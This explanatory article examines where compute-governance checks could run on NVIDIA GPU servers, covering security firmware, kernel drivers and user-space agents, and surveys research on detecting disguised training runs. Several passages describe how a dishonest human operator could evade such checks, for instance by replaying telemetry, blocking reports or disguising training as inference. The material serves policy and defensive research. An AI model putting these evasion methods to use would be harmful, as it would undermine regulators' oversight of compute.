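# Where to run governance checks on AI chips: GPU security firmware, host drivers or user-space agents

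## The software and firmware layers of a GPU server

A governance check on an AI chip is code that tests whether someone's use of the chip follows a rule. The rule may limit where the chip can be, require a licence for it, or cap how much computing it does. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI companies use by the thousand to train and run their models. The American company NVIDIA designs most of them. A GPU server has several processors that could run the code. The chipmaker can put the code in firmware, the built-in software of small control processors inside the GPU. The code can also go in the driver, through which the server's operating system controls the GPU, or the company that runs the server can install it as an ordinary program.

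Interest in these checks comes largely from export controls. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some through. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the chips could help enforce the controls. A security module on each data-centre chip would stop the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. Many of the parts already exist. AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA sell chips that can check their own software and prove their identity. The companies built those features to protect customers from attackers, but a governance check would have to work when the customer is the likely attacker.

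*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how NVIDIA's security features work on a Linux server with two AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. Suppose a company, the *operator*, runs that server under a rule that caps its computing, and could make money by exceeding the cap. The *host* is the server the GPUs are plugged into, including its CPUs, operating system, storage and network connection. The operator has full administrative control of the host, so it can change any file on the disk, install a different operating system or unplug the network cable. How well a check holds up depends on how much of it the operator can control through the host.

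### From the operator's programs to the fixed hardware

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can replace it | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-space program | Anyone | The operator | Nothing, unless the operator sets up a check |
| Driver library | NVIDIA | The operator | Nothing, unless the operator sets up a check |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA or Linux developers | The operator | The host's Secure Boot, if the operator leaves it on |
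| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA; the operator can choose among signed versions | Code that the GPU has already verified |
| Security processor's firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | A boot ROM inside the GPU and, on some boards, a separate chip |
| Fixed hardware (boot ROM, fuses) | NVIDIA | Nobody, once the chip has left the factory | Nothing; every other check starts from it |

User space is the part of an operating system where ordinary programs run, without direct access to the hardware. The operator's training code runs there, and so would a *user-space agent*, a monitoring program that reads data from the driver and reports it. The operator can stop, delete or replace the agent.

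The driver library sits below the programs and turns their requests into commands for the chip. NVIDIA's library is part of CUDA, its software for general computing on GPUs. It is distributed without source code, which makes it hard to read but does little to protect it. Gu and colleagues loaded modified libraries alongside NVIDIA's closed ones to observe what happened during a run.

The *kernel driver* runs in the core of the operating system with full privileges on the host CPU. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules, and Gu and colleagues added their own tracking code to them. A second driver, nova-core, is being developed inside the Linux kernel, with NVIDIA engineers among its authors. An operator can also bypass the driver. In the H100's normal mode, a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory directly. Gu and colleagues read the whole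 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, and found that 7.94 per cent of the fields returned non-zero values and 80.25 per cent returned errors. When they switched on confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from whoever runs the host, the share returning non-zero values fell to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields. The GPU can therefore block the host from reading most of its registers. But the host's own tools can change the mode, so this protection is a poor way to enforce a rule that the operator dislikes.

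The next layer runs inside the GPU, on the *GPU System Processor* (GSP) that NVIDIA GPUs have contained since the Turing generation. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA as saying that it split its driver into a part that still runs on the host CPU and a part called GSP-RM (for "resource manager"), which runs on the GSP and takes over initialisation and management tasks. The GSP-RM files sit on the host's disk next to the driver. The operator can delete them or swap them for another signed version, but the GPU will not run edited files because it checks NVIDIA's signature first.

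NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the manual for driver version 575.64, documents a setting that turns GSP firmware off. The driver on the CPU traditionally performed the tasks that moved to the GSP. A check inside GSP firmware would therefore need a GPU that cannot do useful work without that firmware. Otherwise, an operator could disable the check by changing the setting, and signing the firmware file would not prevent this.

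### Signatures, secure boot, rollback protection and attestation

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. NVIDIA uses a secret private key to compute a signature for a firmware file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If the operator removes the instruction from a firmware file that stops the GPU when a licence runs out, the file will have a different hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) and the old signature will no longer match. The operator cannot make a new one without NVIDIA's private key. A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove quality, because firmware with a security hole can also have a valid signature.

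Secure boot applies that test in a chain. Code that nobody can change checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on until the device is running. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that hardware prevents changes to the firmware from when it loads until the next reset.

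The host has its own secure boot, which is easy to confuse with the GPU's. The motherboard stores certificates, its firmware checks the operating system's boot loader against them, and the kernel later checks the signatures of drivers. The technique is the same, but on the host the operator ultimately controls which keys are trusted. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *No video output, no DRM devices detected, BIOS inaccessible*, Secure Boot had blocked NVIDIA's own kernel module on a user's machine, and the suggested fix was for the user to enrol a key. In *PowerEdge: XE8640 GPU ERoT Update Failed*, Dell tells owners of an H100 server to disable Secure Boot so that a firmware update can go through. Because the operator can add keys or turn it off, host Secure Boot can help an operator keep out intruders but doesn't protect a regulator against the operator.

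Signature checks also don't stop an operator from reinstalling old firmware, because an old file keeps its valid signature. If version 5 lets an operator skip the licence test and version 6 fixes the fault, the operator will want to reinstall version 5. *Rollback protection* prevents this. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes how it works on the company's automotive chips. The hardware holds a counter that can only increase, and the boot process blocks software whose version is too old for the counter. Once the counter reaches 6, version 5 no longer loads, even though its signature is valid.

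The protection this counter gives depends on who can raise it and when. On the automotive platform, NVIDIA burns the ratchet fuses, which are one-way switches in the silicon, on the production line, and software cannot set them. This seems to keep old firmware off new chips without changing which versions chips already sold will accept. For data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a one-way step that happens after sale. Once a Hopper GPU has firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. "Not supported" could mean that the chip blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it.

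Secure boot acts inside the GPU, while *attestation* lets someone elsewhere find out which chip and firmware they are dealing with. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, each GPU leaves the factory with a unique key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign reports. A report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a firmware image or a configuration. A program called the verifier compares these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

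A GPU's report on its firmware reaches the verifier through the host. Five certificates link the report to NVIDIA, and the verifier gets two of them from the GPU and three from the kernel driver. An altered driver could supply a false root certificate, on which the others depend, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own. Suppose the operator tells a regulator that all eight GPUs run version 6, when one of them runs version 5. The operator can block that GPU's report but cannot change the hash in it, so if the report arrives, the hash will not match the one expected for version 6. The regulator can learn from the report which firmware is on the chip, but the firmware would have to record how long the chip has been computing and for whom.

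### How an Ampere GPU starts

NVIDIA's A100, H100 and B200 GPUs belong to three successive generations, called Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell respectively. The boot process changed between Ampere and Hopper.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, NVIDIA GPUs contain several small processors of a type called Falcon, and code runs on them at one of three privilege levels. Heavy-secure code has access to nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware itself verifies its signature. Light-secure and non-secure code have fewer rights, and a Falcon already running heavy-secure code has to load them. On an Ampere GPU the sequence runs as follows:

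1. After a reset, a program called FWSEC runs from the GPU's own ROM. It verifies and loads code for other small processors, and it has finished by the time the host loads its driver, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains.
2. The kernel driver runs one further FWSEC command, which fences off a region of GPU memory that only heavy-secure code can then reach.
3. The driver copies a program called Booter from the host to SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU. SEC2's boot ROM verifies the signature and Booter starts in heavy-secure mode.
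4. Booter loads a small bootloader onto the GSP, and the bootloader verifies and loads GSP-RM.

The intermediate bootloader in step 4 appears in Courbot's *gpu: nova-core: process and prepare more firmwares to boot GSP*, a set of kernel patches from September 2025. The documentation omits it and has Booter start GSP-RM directly. In both accounts, the host driver does much of the work of moving the firmware into place, but it cannot itself put GSP-RM on the GSP, because that requires heavy-secure code signed by NVIDIA.

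Courbot's patches also contain a small working example of a version fuse. The Booter file comes with several signatures for different fuse settings. The driver subtracts the fuse's value from a version number in the file and uses the result to pick a signature. With a file at version 3 and a fuse at 1, the result is 2, and the driver takes the third signature because it counts from zero. A fuse at zero is a special case, for which the driver takes the last signature. With the fuse at 4, the result would be negative, so the driver stops with an error. An operator could easily edit that error out of the driver, but would gain nothing if, as the design implies, the boot ROM accepts only a signature that matches the fuse.

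### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

Hopper introduced the *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP), and with it a shorter sequence. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets it out:

1. The FSP starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host CPU, and completes its own secure boot.
2. The kernel driver waits for a register to show that the FSP is ready. It then sends one message with the address, in the host's memory, of a firmware image called FMC. The message also contains the image's hash, a public key, a signature and the settings for starting the GSP.
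3. The FSP verifies the signature and starts FMC.
4. FMC authenticates and launches GSP-RM, and the FSP sends the driver a reply of success or error.

Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "first mutable code", the first link in the GSP's chain that NVIDIA can change with an update. They report that the FSP copies the FMC image before checking it, and that FMC does the same with GSP-RM. If the GPU instead checked the files in the host's memory and then copied them, an operator could swap them between the two steps.

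The public description doesn't explain how the chip recognises the public key as NVIDIA's. The chip must have some fixed way to do this, because the key arrives in the same message as the signature, and anyone could sign firmware with their own key and send the matching public key. The kernel documentation omits this step, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say only that unsigned firmware does not run.

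This sequence does not use Booter or FWSEC. *gpu: nova-core: Hopper/Blackwell: skip GFW boot waiting* (Hubbard, 2026) therefore removes a wait for the older boot firmware when nova-core starts one of these chips. However, Blackwell may be less uniform than the documentation suggests. Gu and colleagues conclude from reading NVIDIA's own driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, by a similar process.

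### The security processor, the GSP and the chip on the board

People use "security firmware" for the code on both the FSP and the GSP. The FSP is the security processor, which checks signatures and starts the other firmware. It also handles requests about device settings, such as error correction and the links between GPUs, but the kernel documentation describes only a single query early in the boot. The GSP manages the GPU for as long as it runs, and the kernel driver sends it commands throughout. A check in the FSP's boot code could keep an unlicensed GPU from starting. But a server can run for weeks between resets, so GSP firmware is the natural place for a check that has to act when a licence expires during that time.

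A drawback of running code on the GSP is that it depends on messages from the host. Gu and colleagues intercepted this traffic and decoded 1,588 types of command. Confidential computing encrypted the commands themselves but left most of the bookkeeping data around them readable and open to change, so a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands. A check on the GSP that counted, for instance, the jobs the driver announced would have to account for such tampering.

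SEC2 is the third processor. On Ampere it runs Booter; on Hopper it mainly serves confidential computing. Sources differ on which processor handles attestation. Gu and colleagues, relying on NVIDIA's patents, say it is SEC2, but in an NVIDIA talk they cite, it was the FSP. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a partition of the GSP does the signing. Gu and colleagues think the choice between SEC2 and the FSP doesn't affect security, since both are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. The choice doesn't matter for a governance check either, because the operator controls none of the three processors.

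NVIDIA's H100 documents also mention a component called the CEC, ERoT or "external root of trust". A root of trust is the component where a chain of checks begins. The FSP is the internal root of trust, and the external one is a separate microcontroller on the circuit board, a Microchip CEC1736. According to the forum thread, the microcontroller starts before the FSP, controls the flash memory that stores the firmware, and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates the same firmware again.

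The reply in that thread describes the board chip as the start of the chain "if present", and it is not always there. During a shortage of an earlier model, the CEC1712, NVIDIA told customers that it would sell some data-centre products both with and without the chip. Products without it kept secure boot, secure updates and rollback protection, but lost firmware attestation. The term "ERoT" also does not always refer to the GPU. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists separate ERoT firmware for the server's management controller and for its BIOS. A rule that requires "a root of trust" should specify which one.

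### The four jobs of a check

A governance check has up to four jobs. If a licence allows a GPU 1,000 hours of use, something has to count the hours (*measuring*), compare the count with the licence (*deciding*), and slow or stop the GPU at the limit (*enforcing*). If an outside party needs to know the count, something also has to send it to them (*reporting*). These jobs can run in different layers, and a check is only as strong as the weakest job it relies on. A counter in signed firmware does little if the kernel driver stops the GPU, because the operator can edit the driver and leave the counter running.

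Attestation under confidential computing already divides the work this way. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs the report, and the kernel driver helps deliver it. A verifier, which can run in the customer's virtual machine, decides whether the report is good. The customer also handles enforcement. Gu and colleagues note that the user can choose to put the GPU into its ready state when the checks succeed. This suits a bank that rents a GPU and wants to be sure the hardware is genuine. An operator under a compute cap would also run the verification and enforcement steps, but would have a strong incentive to falsify them. CNAS's proposal addresses this, perhaps deliberately, by moving both steps into the chip.

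Checks fail in three ways that call for different remedies. In a *bypass*, the GPU keeps working although the operator has removed the check, altered it or given it a false answer, as with the edited driver. In *non-participation*, the operator stops the check, blocks its reports or never installs it, none of which requires breaking any code. A *forged report* reaches the outside party but contains false data. Signing reports with a key inside the chip is a strong defence against forgery, and signed firmware makes bypass much harder, but neither prevents non-participation.

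How serious non-participation is depends on what the GPU does when communication stops. Nertney and Mandakolathur place denial of service outside the threats that confidential computing addresses, and Gu and colleagues agree that whoever controls the host can cause it at will. That exclusion is reasonable for confidential computing, since a customer who loses access to a GPU loses time but no secrets, but denial of service is the obvious way to evade a governance check. If the GPU keeps running when its reports stop, the operator can simply block them. If it stops without a fresh licence, blocking messages halts the operator's own work, but so does a genuine network failure. An *offline licence*, a signed message that permits one chip a stated amount of work, eases that problem because the chip needs no connection until the allowance runs out.

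### Software control and physical attack

Everything so far assumes an operator who attacks only with software. Such an operator can alter anything on the host CPU, install other firmware versions and reset the GPUs, but must work with the chip as NVIDIA made it. An operator who also attacks the hardware can probe the connection between CPU and GPU, tamper with the board chip or its flash memory, or open the GPU's package to reach the circuits.

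NVIDIA claims protection against only some of the attacks on that list. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing addresses "basic physical attacks", such as devices that listen in on the connection to the GPU, but not sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues list removing the chip's packaging among the excluded attacks, and consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. According to CNAS, makers of confidential computing products do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware, as an operator under a governance rule always does.

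How much this matters depends on the operator. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks. Without inspections, the chip itself has to resist tampering. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to provide adequate hardware security. Software attacks are also easier to repeat across many servers than physical ones. An operator who finds a way past a check in the kernel driver can copy the altered driver to 10,000 servers in an afternoon, whereas an attack that requires opening a GPU usually has to be repeated on each one. The exception is a physical attack that extracts a secret shared by every chip, which would let the operator bypass the check on the other GPUs through software.

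## What each layer can see of a training run

Suppose an engineer starts a training run on an eight-GPU server with PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models. PyTorch passes the model's matrix multiplications to CUDA, and NVIDIA's driver library turns them into commands that the GPU can execute. Most of these commands bypass the kernel driver and the GPU's firmware, even though both sit below the library.

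### How a job reaches the GPU

Yan, Karlin and Grant found in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) that the library handles most requests in user space. It calls the kernel driver only for operations that need the operating system's privileges, such as mapping memory.

Most of these calls come at the start of a job. The library requests a *channel* from the kernel driver, which is a queue of work with its own memory and state. According to *VUDA* (2026), a paper on sharing NVIDIA GPUs between programs, the kernel driver then puts channels into groups that take turns on the GPU, and adds the ready groups to a *runlist* for the GPU's scheduler.

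Some of this set-up presumably also reaches the GSP, through the command and status queues that the Linux kernel documentation describes in *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, so anything it receives about host processes comes through that driver.

The kernel driver also gives the library direct access to a GPU register called the *doorbell*. From then on, the library can submit work without help. A manual that NVIDIA published for its Volta generation lists the steps:

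1. The library writes commands to an area of memory called the pushbuffer.
2. It adds an entry to the channel's queue that points to those commands.
3. It moves a pointer forward to show that the entry is ready.
4. It writes the channel's number to the doorbell.

A hardware unit in the GPU then fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to the compute or copy engines. None of the four steps goes through the kernel driver. Yan and colleagues, who worked from NVIDIA's current open-source driver, describe no role for the GSP in these steps either. Over a month of training, a check in the kernel driver or the GSP might detect little more than a few channels opening on the first day and closing on the last.

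Other chipmakers use the same design. On AMD GPUs, the kernel driver validates and creates a queue, and the application then writes its work there and rings the doorbell itself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*. Microsoft's *User mode work submission* describes doorbells as a feature of most current or upcoming GPUs that schedule work in hardware. Entering the kernel for every batch of commands would take time, so chipmakers have a good reason to let applications submit work without going through the kernel driver.

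A modified kernel driver can still watch the commands. The library depends on the kernel driver for access to the doorbell, so Yan and colleagues gave the library an ordinary page of memory instead of the register and had the CPU pause the program at each write. Their driver read the new commands and then forwarded the write to the GPU. A governance check could do the same to record every data copy and every program launched on the GPU. But the operator can replace the driver, and the check would bring back some of the delay that the doorbell removes.

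A count of these commands would also be a poor measure of computing. Yan and colleagues found that newer CUDA releases use fewer commands to launch CUDA Graphs, which are batches of GPU work that a program prepares once and can launch repeatedly. Updating CUDA could therefore lower the count even if the operator trained the same model.

### What code in each layer can read

| Reading | User-space agent | Kernel driver | GPU firmware | Signed by the GPU? |
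|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library calls, PyTorch operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Processes and their GPU memory | Yes | Yes | Only what the driver sends | No |
| Channels and memory mappings | Little | Yes | Only what the driver sends | No |
| Utilisation, tensor-core activity | Yes, through the driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power, temperature, clocks, faults | Yes, through the driver | Yes | Yes | No |
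| Network and storage traffic | Yes | No, other drivers handle it | Only traffic on the GPU's own links | No |
| Firmware versions and settings | Yes, through the driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The user-space agent has the fullest description of the job. *EROICA* (2025), a paper on finding performance faults in large training runs, lists the tools such an agent can use. PyTorch's profiler reports each operation with its timing, and network cards report packets and bytes. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) reports a GPU's utilisation, temperature, power, memory use and errors, and a related tool, DCGM, collects such data across a cluster. If the operator is honest, an agent could report which model is training and how long each step takes. But the operator chooses the names of programs and files, so a process called "chat-server" may be training a model.

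Counters are harder to mislabel. Modern GPUs contain *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply matrices, and a high reading on the counter for their activity suggests AI work. *Workload Classification & Health States*, a guide from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, classes a GPU as "tensor-heavy" when its tensor cores are at least 50 per cent active and its main compute units at least 60 per cent. It attributes such a reading to either deep-learning training or large-scale inference (running a finished model), so enforcing a rule that restricts training but allows inference would require more than this counter.

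Software on the host decides which events the most detailed counters count. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) explains that each compute unit, cache slice and memory channel in an NVIDIA GPU has its own counters. A closed NVIDIA library prepares their configuration, and the CUDA driver writes it to the GPU. A check that relied on these counters would first have to stop the host from changing what they count.

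The kernel driver has less detail about the job but a good record of which processes are using the GPU. It handles memory allocations and channels for every process, and Yan and colleagues used its channel records to find the commands in memory. If one process holds 70 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs for a month, the server is probably running a large model, but the allocation doesn't show whether the model is being trained or answering questions.

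Firmware is the layer closest to the sensors. An H100 can already measure floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on its links to the host and other GPUs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which draws on an earlier RAND Corporation analysis. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a compute meter but also the weakest against a dishonest operator, because NVIDIA built them for debugging.

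Firmware could in principle read much more. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware occasionally save a copy of the model weights in the GPU's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including data, settings and intermediate weights, and an inspector would check the saved copies against it. The inspector would learn far more about a run this way than from clock speeds and temperatures, but the log would contain a company's most valuable secrets. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues list intellectual property leakage among the problems that any such mechanism has to solve.

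### Which readings the host could alter

A power reading starts at a sensor and goes through GPU firmware, the kernel driver and NVML before it reaches the agent, which sends it over the network. The operator controls everything after the firmware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator's software could invent readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while another one runs. If the agent signs the reading, the signature protects it only from that point on, so a false value from the driver would still get a valid signature.

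The GPU signs a much smaller set of facts, the firmware measurements in its attestation report. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for example, sends these signed measurements alongside telemetry that an agent collects on the host. The GPU doesn't sign that telemetry, so a regulator could trust the reported firmware version without being able to rely on the reported power use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, describe what extending that trust to telemetry would require. The monitor would have to read values from a source the operator cannot change. Something on the GPU would then sign them with a key rooted in hardware and include a fresh random number in each exchange, so that the operator could not reuse old readings. The regulator would also need proof that the monitoring program is genuine. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham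 (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, neither the tamper-resistant read paths nor the attested monitoring firmware exists yet.

Confidential computing solves part of this problem, but in its full mode, CC-On, NVIDIA disables all performance counters on the H100 because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. The magazine ACM Queue reports that the hardware enforces this. A separate mode, CC-DevTools, turns the counters back on for developers tuning their programs, and the GPU's attestation report shows when that mode is active.

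So a regulator could verify which mode a GPU is in, but the mode that best protects the GPU from its host also removes the counters that a compute meter would use. Both descriptions cover only performance counters, so it is unclear what happens to power and temperature readings. NVIDIA could perhaps add a feature that lets signed firmware use the counters while hiding them from the host, but customers who bought confidential computing for privacy might well object.

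### Clock cycles and operations

A cap on training usually limits the number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A chip can count clock cycles more easily, but the number of operations per cycle can vary widely.

Take a run on 1,024 H100s that lasts 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each GPU can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and the run achieves 40 per cent of that. The total is:

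1,024 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^24 operations

That is about a tenth of the European threshold. If the clock runs at 1.7 GHz throughout, each chip also counts:

1.7 × 10^9 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.4 × 10^15 cycles

The 40 per cent figure appears only in the first calculation. A GPU's clock keeps running while the GPU waits for data from another server, so a training run can do much less arithmetic in the same number of cycles.

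| Share of peak arithmetic rate | Operations on all 1,024 GPUs | Cycles on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.63 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^15 |
| 40% | 1.05 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^15 |
| 10% | 2.6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^15 |

At 10 per cent, the number of operations falls to a quarter of the original run's, but the cycle count may hardly change. Real clock speeds vary with load and temperature, so the last column would not be quite constant. The "GPU utilisation" figure that NVML reports doesn't show the drop in operations either, because it measures how much of the time the GPU was running something, not how much arithmetic it did.

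A cycle count can still set an upper limit on operations. Suppose a regulator wants to keep this cluster below 10^24 operations and can only count cycles. It has to assume that every chip works at its peak rate, so it can allow each chip about 1.7 × 10^15 cycles, or 11.4 days. An operator running at 40 per cent of peak would stay under the limit, but would have done only 4 × 10^23 operations when the allowance ran out.

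Even that limit depends on the number format. Kimpson and colleagues write the operation rate as F = N × f, where f is the clock frequency and N is the number of operations completed per cycle, which varies with the format. For the older A100, they give peak rates of 19.5 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers on its ordinary cores, 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. The chip can therefore complete 32 times as many operations per cycle in one format as in another, so a meter would have to record the format or assume the fastest one.

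Power is another candidate for a measure, since every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation also varies, with the number format, the values being multiplied, the voltage and the distance the data has to travel. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* works out how much hidden computing this uncertainty could conceal, even from an inspector with a perfect power meter outside the operator's control. If the operator has declared D operations, energy alone limits the hidden ones to:

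hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, ΔE is the uncertainty about overheads such as idle power, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. As an invented example, suppose a declared operation uses between 0.6 and 1.0 units and a hidden one uses 0.5. If the operator runs the declared work at 0.6 while the inspector has to allow for 1.0, the difference of 0.4 is enough for 0.8 hidden operations per declared one. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the limit is the smaller of the amounts that the spare energy and the spare time allow.

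Total energy alone limits hidden work too loosely to enforce a cap. Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that an operator could hide at most 1.16 times the work the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, and it may be that no real schedule of work reaches it, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. If that lower figure held for the H100s in the example, the operator could hide about 1.08 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the declared run. Extra conditions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work at an observed clock speed and voltage, reduced the bound to 0.059 in the most restricted case.

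### Telling training from inference

The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. Training a model on some text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because the GPU also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust its weights. Each round of training ends with an *optimiser update*, when the GPU changes the weights. Power tends to dip during this update because it is mostly limited by memory speed. A check that enforces a rule allowing inference but restricting training could look for this repeated pattern.

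Earlier classifiers had identified training with about 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no one had systematically tested them against attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. They recorded nine NVML readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic to the host, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

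The two researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. To test it on an unfamiliar kind of disguise, they left one of 20 families of disguise out of its training data and measured its accuracy on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises whose designer had access to the classifier's inner workings. Detection rates for those disguises alone ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. The hardest to detect was a mix of inference and *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a less resource-intensive form of training that changes only a small part of a model.

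Runs that used several GPUs were easier to detect, and at least 99.6 per cent of them were caught. This is partly because GPUs that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. The result is encouraging for detecting large training runs, but the largest systems tested had eight GPUs, so it is only indirect evidence about a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable if the suspect is a cloud customer who rents GPUs and has no control over the host, so the cloud company can run the classifier in an ordinary user-space agent. If the suspect is the cloud company itself, the same agent is nearly worthless, because the company can feed it readings recorded during earlier inference.

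Gargiulo and Kulp bypassed the host by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. The classifier detected three of these at least 99 per cent of the time, without having seen that type of disguise before. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, at 48 to 88 per cent depending on the model, but detection rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a check for the power dip of the optimiser update. An agent that polls NVML once a second would miss much of this fine detail.

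Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but trained his detector only on permitted work. It flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,024 monitored GPUs would produce about 116 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is weak evidence for a rate. Kimpson used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise to evade the detector.

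The detector needs a recording that covers all permitted work and contains no training. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of permitted idling, which an inspector would notice at once. Including training in the recording is more dangerous, because the detector can then miss hidden training without any false alarms to reveal the problem. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the GPU while they record.

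A meter on the building's power supply could cover many servers at once. GPUs in a large run typically compute and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tracked this rhythm in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, by varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. That disguise hid up to 73 per cent of the windows, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, an operator using the disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off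 the detector, and the results still need confirmation at a real data centre.

Both kinds of meter sit outside the host and don't need a signature from the GPU, but someone has to install and guard them. Inside the server, signed firmware would be the best place for a classifier meant to monitor the operator, if NVIDIA gave it a protected way to read the sensors.

### What one server's data leaves out

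Even perfect readings from one server would leave out most of the context of a run. The 1,024 GPUs in the example fill 128 servers, and each server performs about 8.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. An agent can record that its server exchanges a lot of data with certain network addresses, but it cannot determine whether the machines at those addresses are training the same model. If the operator has disguised the traffic, it also cannot determine whether they are training at all. O'Gara and colleagues treat identifying which chips are connected in a run as a separate verification problem, and suggest encrypted links between chips as one way to address it.

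Adding up operations across servers also requires the counters to communicate securely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate secure processor for each AI chip. These processors would exchange authenticated messages so that they could apply a rule to a job that spans many chips. Without something similar, each server would report only its own small count, and a central office would have to work out which counts belong to the same job.

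The customer's identity is missing too. A user account on the host may be called "research3", but the person or company behind it appears only in contracts and billing records. Ansari notes that cloud companies already keep records of each customer's chip-hours and hardware, and could be required to verify who their customers are, as banks do. But each company's records cover only its own services, so they show only part of a run that a customer splits between several providers. An organisation that owns its servers has no provider to keep records on it.

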